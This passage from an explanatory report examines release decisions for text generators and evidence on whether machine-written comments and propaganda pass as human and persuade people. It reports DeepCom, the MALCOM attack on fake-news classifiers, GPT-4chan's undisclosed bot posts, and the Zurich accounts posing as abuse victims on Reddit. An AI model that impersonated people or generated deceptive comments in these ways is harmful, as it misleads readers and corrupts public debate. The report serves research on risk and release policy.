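Reports at the time disagreed about what the team had released. The Irish Times' *Microsoft creates bot that generates fake news comments* reported that the code was on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and that nothing could stop skilled people from misusing it. Vice originally reported the same, but in a correction on 7 October it said that DeepCom had only a project page on GitHub and that nobody had ever shared the source code outside Microsoft.

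The mistake was understandable because the researchers had made the claim themselves. In September they wrote that their source code and the Yahoo data were available online, and listed the release of the data as one of four contributions. The October version lists three contributions and leaves out both claims. Microsoft's web page for *Read, Attend and Comment*, which went up on 1 October, links to the paper but has no code or data.

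The researchers announced a release before the outcry and removed the announcement when they revised the paper. If Vice's correction is right, they had no code to take down. Research teams sometimes create an empty page before a conference and fill it later, which would explain how the paper could point to code that wasn't there. The correction does not cover the Yahoo data, so it is unclear whether that was ever online. Neither version of the paper offers the trained weights.

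Neither the researchers nor Microsoft seems to have explained why the release did not go ahead. OpenAI had at least given its reasons for holding back GPT-2 and invited others to dispute them. With DeepCom, outsiders can only compare two versions of the paper and guess that criticism stopped the release.

Withholding the code was a modest obstacle to copying the system. The paper gives the equations, the training procedure and most of the settings, and the Tencent data was already public. A competent team could have attempted a copy, although a student's failed attempt to copy GPT-2 that summer had shown how much can go wrong without the original code.

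### A weak tool with a bad purpose?

The Register doubted that DeepCom could do much harm yet, because its comments were short and too simple to provoke much reaction. The point about simplicity is reasonable, but genuine comments are short too. The template behind more than a million comments in the net neutrality case was also far cruder than DeepCom.

Patrick Durusau (2019) made a stronger argument for the researchers in his blog post *Automatic News Comment Generation*. He had followed a tweet that called the paper "dangerous" and was not impressed. He argued that anyone who wanted abusive or inane comments could copy them from Facebook or Twitter and post them on a schedule, with far less effort than building DeepCom would take.

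The team's own ratings allow a partial test of this. The program that reused human comments did roughly what Durusau suggested, and although it chose its comments more carefully, most of them were off topic. Copying is therefore good enough for spam and abuse, but DeepCom was better at producing comments relevant to a particular story, and that relevance would help fake comments pass as the views of many real readers.

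But there were alternatives to copying besides DeepCom. By late September 2019, anyone could download the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 or Salesforce's still larger CTRL and fine-tune it on scraped comments, as OpenAI had done with Amazon reviews. Nobody compared the programs directly, but a larger general model would probably have written at least as well as DeepCom, which had learned only from news articles and their comments. Releasing DeepCom therefore added little risk.

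The benefits were also small, and on this point the critics had the better case. Withholding DeepCom's code deprived people only of automatic news comments, whereas GPT-2 had many uses. Labeled comments will hardly make an empty website look busy, and readers will take unlabeled ones for the views of real people. The Irish Times was wrong to write that the first version suggested the comments could pass as human. But the researchers did not propose a label in September, and two of their three uses make little sense with one.

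The remaining use, the chatbot, does make sense, because a user who talks to a program about the news knows that its opinions are not a person's. The researchers probably had Microsoft's XiaoIce in mind, since the paper they cite on chatbots is about it. They had already listed chatbots in September, so they did not invent this purpose to answer their critics. In October they also argued that demonstrating such techniques helps people understand "potentially troubling applications". This argument would have been more persuasive if they had tested whether readers could recognise the generated comments, or how a website might detect them.

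Other researchers continued the work. *Generating Diversified Comments via Reader-Aware Topic Modeling and Saliency Detection* (2021) aimed for the variety that DeepCom's comments had lacked. Someone running fake accounts would also want that variety. The paper's ethics statement repeats DeepCom's warning about fake comments almost word for word. It suggests a writing assistant that drafts comments for users, and justifies the research partly by citing the Grover team's argument for building generators as a defence. That argument is much weaker for texts as short as comments.

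### MALCOM, a comment generator built for attack

A year after DeepCom, researchers at Pennsylvania State University built a comment generator with an openly malicious purpose, which was to fool programs that judge whether a news story is true (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020, *MALCOM*). Some of these programs use readers' comments as evidence, because people often object to false stories in the comments. An attacker who can't edit a story can therefore try to fool the program by adding a comment.

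MALCOM, like DeepCom, generates a comment from the article one word at a time, but it is also trained to make the comments resemble real ones and stay close to the headline's topic. Another part of the training passes each comment to a classifier and adjusts the generator until the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants. One classifier correctly labeled a Guardian story as real, then labeled it fake after the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago" was added.

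The researchers tested MALCOM on celebrity news and on rumours about breaking events. When a story had no comments yet, MALCOM got the classifier it had trained against to label the story "real" 97 to 98 per cent of the time. Against five classifiers it had not seen, it succeeded about 89 per cent of the time on average. These figures are less dramatic than they look, because a version without the attack training already got the desired verdict 43 per cent of the time on the celebrity news, and the classifiers were only 61 to 78 per cent accurate before the attack. Le and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had the same training data as the defender.

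The researchers compared MALCOM with copying a real comment from a related story that had the desired label, much as Durusau had proposed for spammers. They reported that copying worked against the unseen classifiers about 74 per cent of the time, around 15 percentage points less than MALCOM. MALCOM's comments were also stealthier against a spelling filter, which removed about a third of the real comments but fewer of MALCOM's.

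Unlike the DeepCom team, Le and colleagues tested whether people could recognise machine-written comments, using more than 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers picked out the machine-written comment 54 per cent of the time when they saw it next to a human one, and were right about 60 per cent of the time when they judged comments one at a time. Neither result was significantly better than guessing, but the second was based on only 46 and 56 responses, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

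Le and colleagues released their code on GitHub with the commands for each stage of training, so a user can produce a working attacker without reconstructing the method from the paper. The repository's sample output comes from a model after very little training. It is a comment consisting almost entirely of the word "goodness", but it still changed a classifier's verdict on a true story from real to fake.

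Penn State explained in *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments* that the researchers hoped to help developers build classifiers that could resist such attacks. The paper suggests defences including filters for misspelled or irrelevant comments, verified accounts, and training the classifiers on malicious comments.

This defensive argument is stronger for MALCOM than it would have been for DeepCom. MALCOM exploits a flaw in one kind of software, and the people who run that software can retrain it or stop counting comments as evidence. The code is also of limited use to someone who wants to persuade people, because the training rewards comments for changing a classifier's verdict, regardless of what readers think. A program that impersonates commenters exploits the ordinary assumption that a comment comes from a person, which developers cannot patch.

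## What rules for releasing code came out of these disputes?

In 2019 each research team made its own rules. OpenAI wrote contracts for its partners, the Grover team vetted applicants, and the DeepCom researchers rewrote their paper within days. Conferences and research organisations then began writing rules for the whole field, and companies that host other people's models had to decide which models to keep. Three controversies between 2022 and 2025 show how developers and hosts behaved when there was no rule or when researchers ignored one.

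### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher published a video about GPT-4chan, a text generator that he had used to post on the message board 4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, on posts from 2016 to 2019 in the board's politics section, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. His bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts there in a few days without revealing that they were bots. Users eventually guessed because the bots posted so often.

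According to Andrey Kurenkov's reconstruction of the affair in The Gradient, Kilcher released the weights on Hugging Face with code for running the model on a server and a model card, a standard document describing a model's uses, tests and limits. He withheld the posting program. The model card strongly advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits, although he had just used it to flood a forum.

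Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. It first left the weights up and disabled only the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, disapproved of the 4chan experiment but thought that Kilcher had given adequate warnings and that researchers could learn from the model. On 7 June, as Fortune (2022) reported, the company rushed out a first version of gated access. Soon afterwards it blocked downloads completely.

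Much of the argument took place on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, a user called KCramer said they could understand training a model on 4chan but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, also objected to the open download. She pointed out that medical researchers often share sensitive data through a registration system, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. One such database also requires a course in research ethics. Kilcher asked her to name a harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

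This was a fair question about marginal risk. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were public, so a programmer could have repeated the fine-tuning. Kurenkov replied that Kilcher had saved that programmer the work, and that it was absurd to demand proof of harm within days of the release. The release did save work, but probably not much, since anyone who wanted to flood a forum still had to write the posting program and get past the site's defences.

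The model also had little research value. Kilcher reported that it slightly outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and Kurenkov suspected that fine-tuning had merely made the answers more random.

In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, posting as ykilcher, offered to accept warnings, registration or almost any other condition to keep the model available. Hugging Face refused because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research. Its staff also wrote that Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release and that they should have asked him to wait. A delay then would have achieved more than the block did, because people had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and others put copies on the Internet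 Archive and shared them by torrent. Hugging Face made Kilcher remove the torrents' file checksums from the model card but let him keep a link to his project website, even if that site explained how to get the model.

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. By early July 360 people had signed it, including Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised DeepCom. The signatories accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on hateful text, for instance to detect it. They objected to the deceptive posting, so their statement offered little guidance on whether to keep distributing the weights, the question Hugging Face had faced.

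### Galactica

In November 2022 Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a model trained on 106 billion tokens of scientific text, but left the weights online. Visitors could ask the demo for summaries or whole articles, and scientists soon found that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Vice quoted Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who feared "an era of deep scientific fakes". Others complained that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of Meta's filters.

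Meta's Galactica demo lasted three days. Snoswell and Burgess (2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*) noted that the code was still available to everyone. Meta said the models remained available "for researchers", but it did not check who was downloading them. In July 2026 the largest version was still on Hugging Face, where its page, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

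Whether closing only the demo was sensible depends on the danger Meta had in mind. It protected honest users who trusted false citations, because they were most likely to encounter those citations in the demo. Someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk would have preferred the weights, and Meta did nothing to stop that.

Willison (2023) quotes a member of the Galactica team looking back on the launch. Eight people had built the model, far fewer than worked on comparable systems. They knew what critics might say, but under the workload they "lost sight of the obvious" and released a demo without checks. They had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but journalists tried the demo on other subjects.

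Public outcry is also an inconsistent test of whether a model should be released. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and VentureBeat noted that it too gave confident but false answers. OpenAI admitted this openly, but the Galactica team had also warned users, with four disclaimers on its demo. ChatGPT stayed online and had 100 million weekly users within a year.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

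Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how researchers linked to the University of Zurich joined these debates between November 2024 and March 2025, posting machine-written comments from 34 accounts. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, their software generated 16 candidate replies, another model chose the winner in a tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the post's author, which a separate model had guessed from that person's earlier posts.

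The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

Unlike Kilcher, these researchers had consulted an ethics committee. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university's committee for the arts and social sciences considered the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The team could not have followed the forum's rules and run the experiment as planned, because the forum bans undisclosed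 AI comments and its moderators later said they would have refused permission.

The committee's advice was not binding. The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, and the university argued that this made the researchers responsible for the project. During the experiment, the team switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without asking the committee again, according to the moderators' post in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025).

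The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after the last comments, and the moderators told their members on 26 April. By then Reddit had removed all but 13 of the accounts for breaking its rules. It banned those 13 and announced legal demands. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Its ethics committee said it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project had yielded "important insights" at minimal risk. But within days the researchers decided not to publish.

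This kept very little secret. The team closed access to its draft by 30 April, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). With Reddit's approval, the moderators released an archive of 1,532 comments, though The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the original total as 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed found that about 65 per cent of the archived comments relied on claims of personal experience, which a language model doesn't have.

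The paper's main result also kept circulating after the paper was withdrawn, though the withdrawal meant that it was not peer reviewed. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) still reported that the AI had been three to six times as successful as people at changing minds. The moderators doubted the study's design, partly because the team had used several different models.

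Hagendorff separates knowledge that is off limits because of how it must be gained from knowledge that is off limits because of what others could do with it. The Zurich case belongs mainly to the first kind. The moderators opposed publication because they wanted to deter other researchers from using their members in the same way, and because they thought the findings were nothing new. Rules about releasing code or papers come too late to prevent this kind of harm, which the researchers had done before they had anything to release.

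In the Horizons interview, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst listed the conditions a study without consent should meet before an ethics committee allows it. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, the question must be one that no other method can answer, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Participants must learn about the study as soon as possible afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. The condition about other methods is the most disputed in this case. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without posting anything, but such a test can't show how unsuspecting people respond in a live debate. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as an abuse victim.

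| Case | What was withdrawn | What stayed available | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | The weights on Hugging Face | Copies on the Internet Archive and by torrent | Hugging Face |
| Galactica | The public demo | The code and all five sizes of the model | Meta |
| Zurich experiment | The planned paper, the draft and the accounts | The comments and a saved copy of the draft | The researchers (paper and draft) and Reddit (accounts) |

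### Rules at six different moments

The later a formal rule applies in a project, the less it can change about the project. In the table, ACL is the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology.

| Rule | Who applies it | When | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics review | A committee at the researchers' institution | Before the research | In the Zurich case, a warning afterwards |
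| Partnership on AI recommendations | Researchers, their managers, conferences and journals | From planning to peer review | Nothing |
| NeurIPS checklist | The conference's organisers and reviewers | At submission | Rejection if the checklist is missing |
| ACL ethics review | Ethics reviewers, who advise the conference chairs | After submission | Acceptance with conditions, or rejection |
| Model card | The developer | At release | Usually nothing |
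| Licence with use restrictions | Whoever owns the rights to the model | After release | Loss of the right to use the model, and possibly a lawsuit |

The Partnership on AI, which had discussed publication rules with OpenAI in 2019, gathered opinions from across the field. In May 2020 it held two public meetings with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute then proposed, among other things, requiring researchers to write impact statements and giving them extra pages to do so. This work led to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which makes six recommendations. Individual researchers should disclose more about their work and discuss its consequences as a normal part of research. Research leaders should review those consequences early in a project and commend people who identify dangers. Conferences and journals should consider how authors address consequences during peer review,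 and set up a separate process for risky papers.

The most valuable advice is to review early, because a team can still change its dataset, experiment or release plan before a project starts. A reviewer who receives the finished paper can do little except ask for more text.

Hagendorff proposed criteria for such a review in 2019. Researchers would consider how large the potential harm is, how soon it could occur, how easily people could obtain the knowledge, how much skill they would need to misuse it, and whether anyone would notice the misuse. Like OpenAI, he gave no formula for combining the criteria, so two careful teams could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

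### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020, NeurIPS first required papers to include a statement on the broader impact of the research. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, but those with purely theoretical results could write that they foresaw none. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

A year later they replaced the statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors had to say whether they had discussed harmful uses, and whether they had described safeguards for releasing any model with a high risk of misuse. The instructions listed language models as an example of such models, and disinformation and fake profiles as examples of harm. Suggested safeguards included usage guidelines, restricted access and filters. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, so they had to think about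 a release but still made the decision themselves.

ACL went further in one respect. It adopted a code of ethics in 2020, and its conferences have since let reviewers refer troubling papers to ethics specialists. The programme chairs can then demand changes before accepting a paper. Authors also complete a checklist on the risks of their work, the intended use of anything they release and, if the research involved people, approval by an ethics board. Under this system, a reviewer of DeepCom could have privately asked for the discussion of misuse that the researchers added only after putting their paper online.

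Critics regard much of this as paperwork, and some evidence supports them, such as the 2021 ethics statement with a warning borrowed from DeepCom. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers at NeurIPS 2020 and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Their collection can't show whether writing a statement led any authors to withhold code or abandon a project.

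The evidence for earlier review is better. Stanford University made some research grants conditional on a review of the project's risks to society, in which a panel discussed the plans with the applicants. Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design. People may overstate how much advice has helped them, especially to those who gave it, and a change in design doesn't necessarily mean withholding anything. Still, the panel could hold up the researchers' funding, which probably made them take its questions more seriously than they would a form at the end. Galactica also provides an answer to the complaint about paperwork, since its developers knew the risks but were too busy to act on them, and a short list of questions before launch can help with that.

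Conference rules have a larger gap, because they apply only to people who want to publish at a conference. Kilcher dropped his plan to write a paper about GPT-4chan, Meta opened Galactica directly to the public, and the Zurich team shared its draft itself. Even researchers who do submit a paper can usually put it and their code online before any reviewer has read it.

### Model cards and licences

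A model card can help careful users avoid mistakes, but it does not stop anyone from misusing the model. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the format in 2018 so that developers would state what a model was for and where it failed. Meta used the format for Galactica, warning that the model often generates made-up information.

Many developers leave warnings out of their model cards. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, downloads tended to rise. A detailed card may therefore help a model spread, which is welcome for most models but unwelcome to anyone worried about misuse.

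A licence can make a warning legally binding. Galactica's licence forbids commercial use, which offers little protection against disinformation because a government or political movement can spread propaganda without selling anything. The licence for BLOOM, a large multilingual model released a month after GPT-4chan, has more relevant terms. It prohibits people from publishing the model's text, including in posts and by bots, without clearly stating that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions.

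Such terms are hard to write precisely. Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled*, the page that replaced GPT-4chan's files, defined misuse as intentionally generating harmful content, such as spam or fake news, on websites that prohibit bots. Kilcher had objected to making misuse depend on other websites' rules. He also opposed a ban on all experiments with people, because some would be useful. His first objection has some force, since the same fake news would not count as misuse on a site that allows bots.

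The more common objection is that nobody can enforce these licences. A developer would have to notice the text, prove which model wrote it, find the person responsible and sue, perhaps in another country. In the Zurich experiment, researchers used Meta's and OpenAI's models for four months despite the companies' rules. Meta's terms for Llama 3.1 forbid users to present the model's output as written by a human, and Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies restrict false online engagement and require people to disclose automated systems. Reddit caught many of the accounts for breaking its own rules, which it could do without knowing anything about the models.

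Defenders can argue that a licence is useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Companies and universities, which have reputations and lawyers, are more likely than an anonymous propagandist to obey the terms. A licence also gives a host a clear reason to remove versions altered for a forbidden purpose. But licences mostly restrain people who were unlikely to run a disinformation campaign, and the restrictions are far from universal. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 reasoning model in 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't limit how people use the model.

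Hosts can act without a lawsuit, which makes their decisions more effective but raises the question of who should make them. Rowan Zellers had been uneasy about his team setting Grover's rules alone, and Hugging Face decided on GPT-4chan by internal discussion. Some users accused the company of policing thought. It could reply that it had no duty to distribute the model and that Kilcher remained free to publish it elsewhere. It also left the public discussion online so that people could contest the decision. That answer is adequate for GPT-4chan, because so little depended on the model, but it would be less so for a widely used one. If a dominant host removed such a model, it would interrupt the work of many people who had done nothing wrong, and they would have no independent body to appeal to.

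## Do machine-written comments and propaganda pass as human and change minds?

Most release decisions since 2019 have rested on the belief that readers would mistake machine-written text for a person's and be swayed by it. Experimenters test the two claims separately. They test whether text passes as human by showing people a mix of human and machine writing and asking who wrote each piece. They test whether it persuades by randomly assigning some people to read it and comparing their opinions with those of people who did not. The results can differ because people may believe a person wrote a comment without being persuaded by it, or may be persuaded by a chatbot they know is a chatbot.

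### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, sent machine-written comments to a US government consultation on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He had been studying how advocacy groups influence legislation, and he told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies.

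For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's. He then used free public code to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 model on them. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept the 1,001 he found most coherent and relevant.

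Between 26 and 30 October, a program on Weiss's laptop entered 1,001 comments into the consultation website at random intervals. The site stopped responding to the laptop after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. All 1,001 got through, making up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 comments the agency received. On the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

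He also tested whether people could tell the machine-written comments from human ones. He recruited 108 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short qualifying test, and showed each of them 20 comments from a pool of 50 machine-written and 50 presumably human ones. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They labelled about a third of the comments in each group as written by a bot. Some of the human comments still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]" from a form letter, which most of the workers took as a sign that a machine had written them.

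The judges had some disadvantages. Weiss had removed the incoherent half of the comments he read, as a real campaign could. The qualifying test also used obvious nonsense as its examples of machine writing, which may have taught them to look for the wrong signs. Weiss put the cost of the whole operation, apart from the survey, at less than $100.

The model Weiss used had been public since February 2019. OpenAI was still withholding the full version when he sent his last comment, but he hadn't needed it. His comments were 75 to 100 words long, and at that length a small model with a human editor was good enough, though a larger one might have saved him some sorting. The staged release therefore gave no protection against this kind of misuse. OpenAI could have hindered him only by withholding the weights of every version, including the smallest, which the Cornell credibility tests had left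 out.

But withholding them would not have made the consultation safe. The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017 got through using simple templates. GPT-2 offered more variety, but Weiss tested its comments only on human readers, not on software that groups similar texts. Comments on Medicaid are also unusually easy to imitate, because people repeat the same arguments and the agency publishes the comments for download. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. These would have been a more direct obstacle than withholding the model, although he acknowledged that people find ways round them.

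A later experiment had a similar result for tweets. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises the work of Spitale and colleagues, who showed 697 people in five English-speaking countries a mix of tweets written by people and tweets written by GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. Participants could not tell them apart. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets as false when a person had written them, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.89 for GPT-3's. The difference was statistically significant but small, and participants recognised most of the false tweets of both kinds.

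Both experiments used models now several generations old, and there is little reason to expect readers to be better at spotting text from newer ones. The best automatic detectors now do much better than these readers did, at least on undisguised text. Neither experiment tested persuasion, and Weiss withdrew his comments before they could affect the decision on Idaho's plan.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

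In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of a language model with working propagandists, published as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences stating the article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write three articles.

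They then surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person rated six claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For two of the claims, the person first read a supporting article written by either GPT-3 or the original propagandist. Ratings of the other four, made without reading an article, served as the baseline.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
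|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| An article by GPT-3, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| An article by GPT-3 from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3 was. Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic after seeing how readers had responded, so some of those articles probably scored well by chance, and there was no similar set of original articles to pick from. In the rest of the table, GPT-3 is roughly as persuasive as the people it might replace. A propagandist using it would have gained cheaper articles in better English, but not more convincing ones.

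The effects are large partly because the claims were obscure. Someone who had never heard that Saudi Arabia might pay for the wall before reading an article saying so has little other information to judge the claim by. The survey asked for people's opinions right after they read a single article, so it could not show how long the effect lasted.

*Generative propaganda* reports a similar survey experiment using articles about the war in Ukraine from DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site that had actually begun using AI. It compared articles from before and after the change. According to Dolan (2025), the site published much more after the change, and its articles were no less credible or persuasive.

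### Chatbots and voters

More recent experiments mostly test conversations. In a 2025 study in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots swayed opponents more than people who already agreed. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

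Chatbots moved opinions more in Canada and Poland, by about 10 points, in tests of about 1,500 and 2,100 people before national elections. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in a test of only 500 people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a question people had probably thought about less than they had about Donald Trump.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The units differ, since a person can rate a candidate 3 points higher and still vote for the other one. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) directly compared leading models with standard campaign advertisements and also found that the models outperformed them, though results varied by model.

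Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these chatbots did not have to pass as human to change minds. Disguise may still matter outside an experiment, where people can close the chat.

### Size, training and truth

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some models more persuasive than others, which bears on what a lab should withhold. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. They did this mostly with another model, and compared its ratings with those of professional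 fact-checkers.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) | Up 4.9 points |
| Choosing the open models' replies with a reward model | 2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Down 16 points for the newer GPT-4o |
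| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | Down 12.5 points |

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points, or about half a point per doubling. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, while Grok-3, which is thought to be much larger, moved them by 9.1. A lab that withholds only its largest model may therefore still release a more persuasive one.

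Small open-weight models can catch up with the help of a reward model, a second model that predicts how far each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the open model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, and matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate successful conversations, made no clear difference.

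However, the small model had help from GPT-4o in catching up. The researchers built the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions. Someone with only the Llama weights would need a comparable set of conversations and another model to train on them. A large open-weight model might work, but the researchers did not test one. But the plain version of Llama already had about two-thirds of the effect, so withholding everything needed for the improvement would still leave most of the persuasive power publicly available.

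Fine-tuning on real comments helped Weiss's small model sound like an ordinary citizen, but fine-tuning on persuasive conversations did not make models noticeably more persuasive. An assessment of an open-weight release has to test both whether the model's text passes as human and whether it persuades people.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the researchers combined every method that increased persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling the largest Llama model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. A propagandist therefore does not need to lie, and a lab that filtered out false statements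 would leave its model with much of its persuasive power.

Lin's team also found that the chatbots made inaccurate claims, although it had told them to stick to facts. In every country, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more such claims.

### What happens when the messages are short

Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested comment-like messages by having people read 200 words by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 without any conversation. Conversations with these models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, which puts the effect of the message alone at about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight, because their very large sample let them measure a gap of 3 points precisely. Tailoring messages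 to the reader had no clear benefit in Argyle and colleagues' study and a benefit of less than half a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

The best evidence on length comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading models with human persuaders, among them 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and about 4 points further after the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies.

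The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. So the researchers made the AI write about 55 words at a time and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, as a person would. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people felt they had learned less from it but rated it as more human.

The long, instant, fact-filled replies that persuade best are also the least like a person's. An operator who wants machine-written comments to blend in therefore has to give up much of that length, speed and detail. Even then, the machine is as persuasive in conversation as a trained debater, which is far from harmless. But it is much cheaper per comment than a debater, so the operator's main gain is again in price.

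These effects also fade. Among participants contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI also raised far more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither detectably affected a new decision to donate.

### From the survey to the comment section

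People in a survey read the text because someone is paying them to. Online they can scroll past it. If only some of the audience reads a message, then

average effect = share who read it × effect on a reader

and a survey measures only the second factor.

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, measured how often Facebook users open the comments on a post. They showed posts by a racial justice organisation to about a million users. Some saw posts with no comments, and others saw posts with two comments that supported the message, two that opposed it, or one of each. Real users had written all the comments. Users had to expand the post to read them, and only about 0.3 per cent did. Yet 86 per cent of the Americans they surveyed said they read comments on social media at least sometimes.

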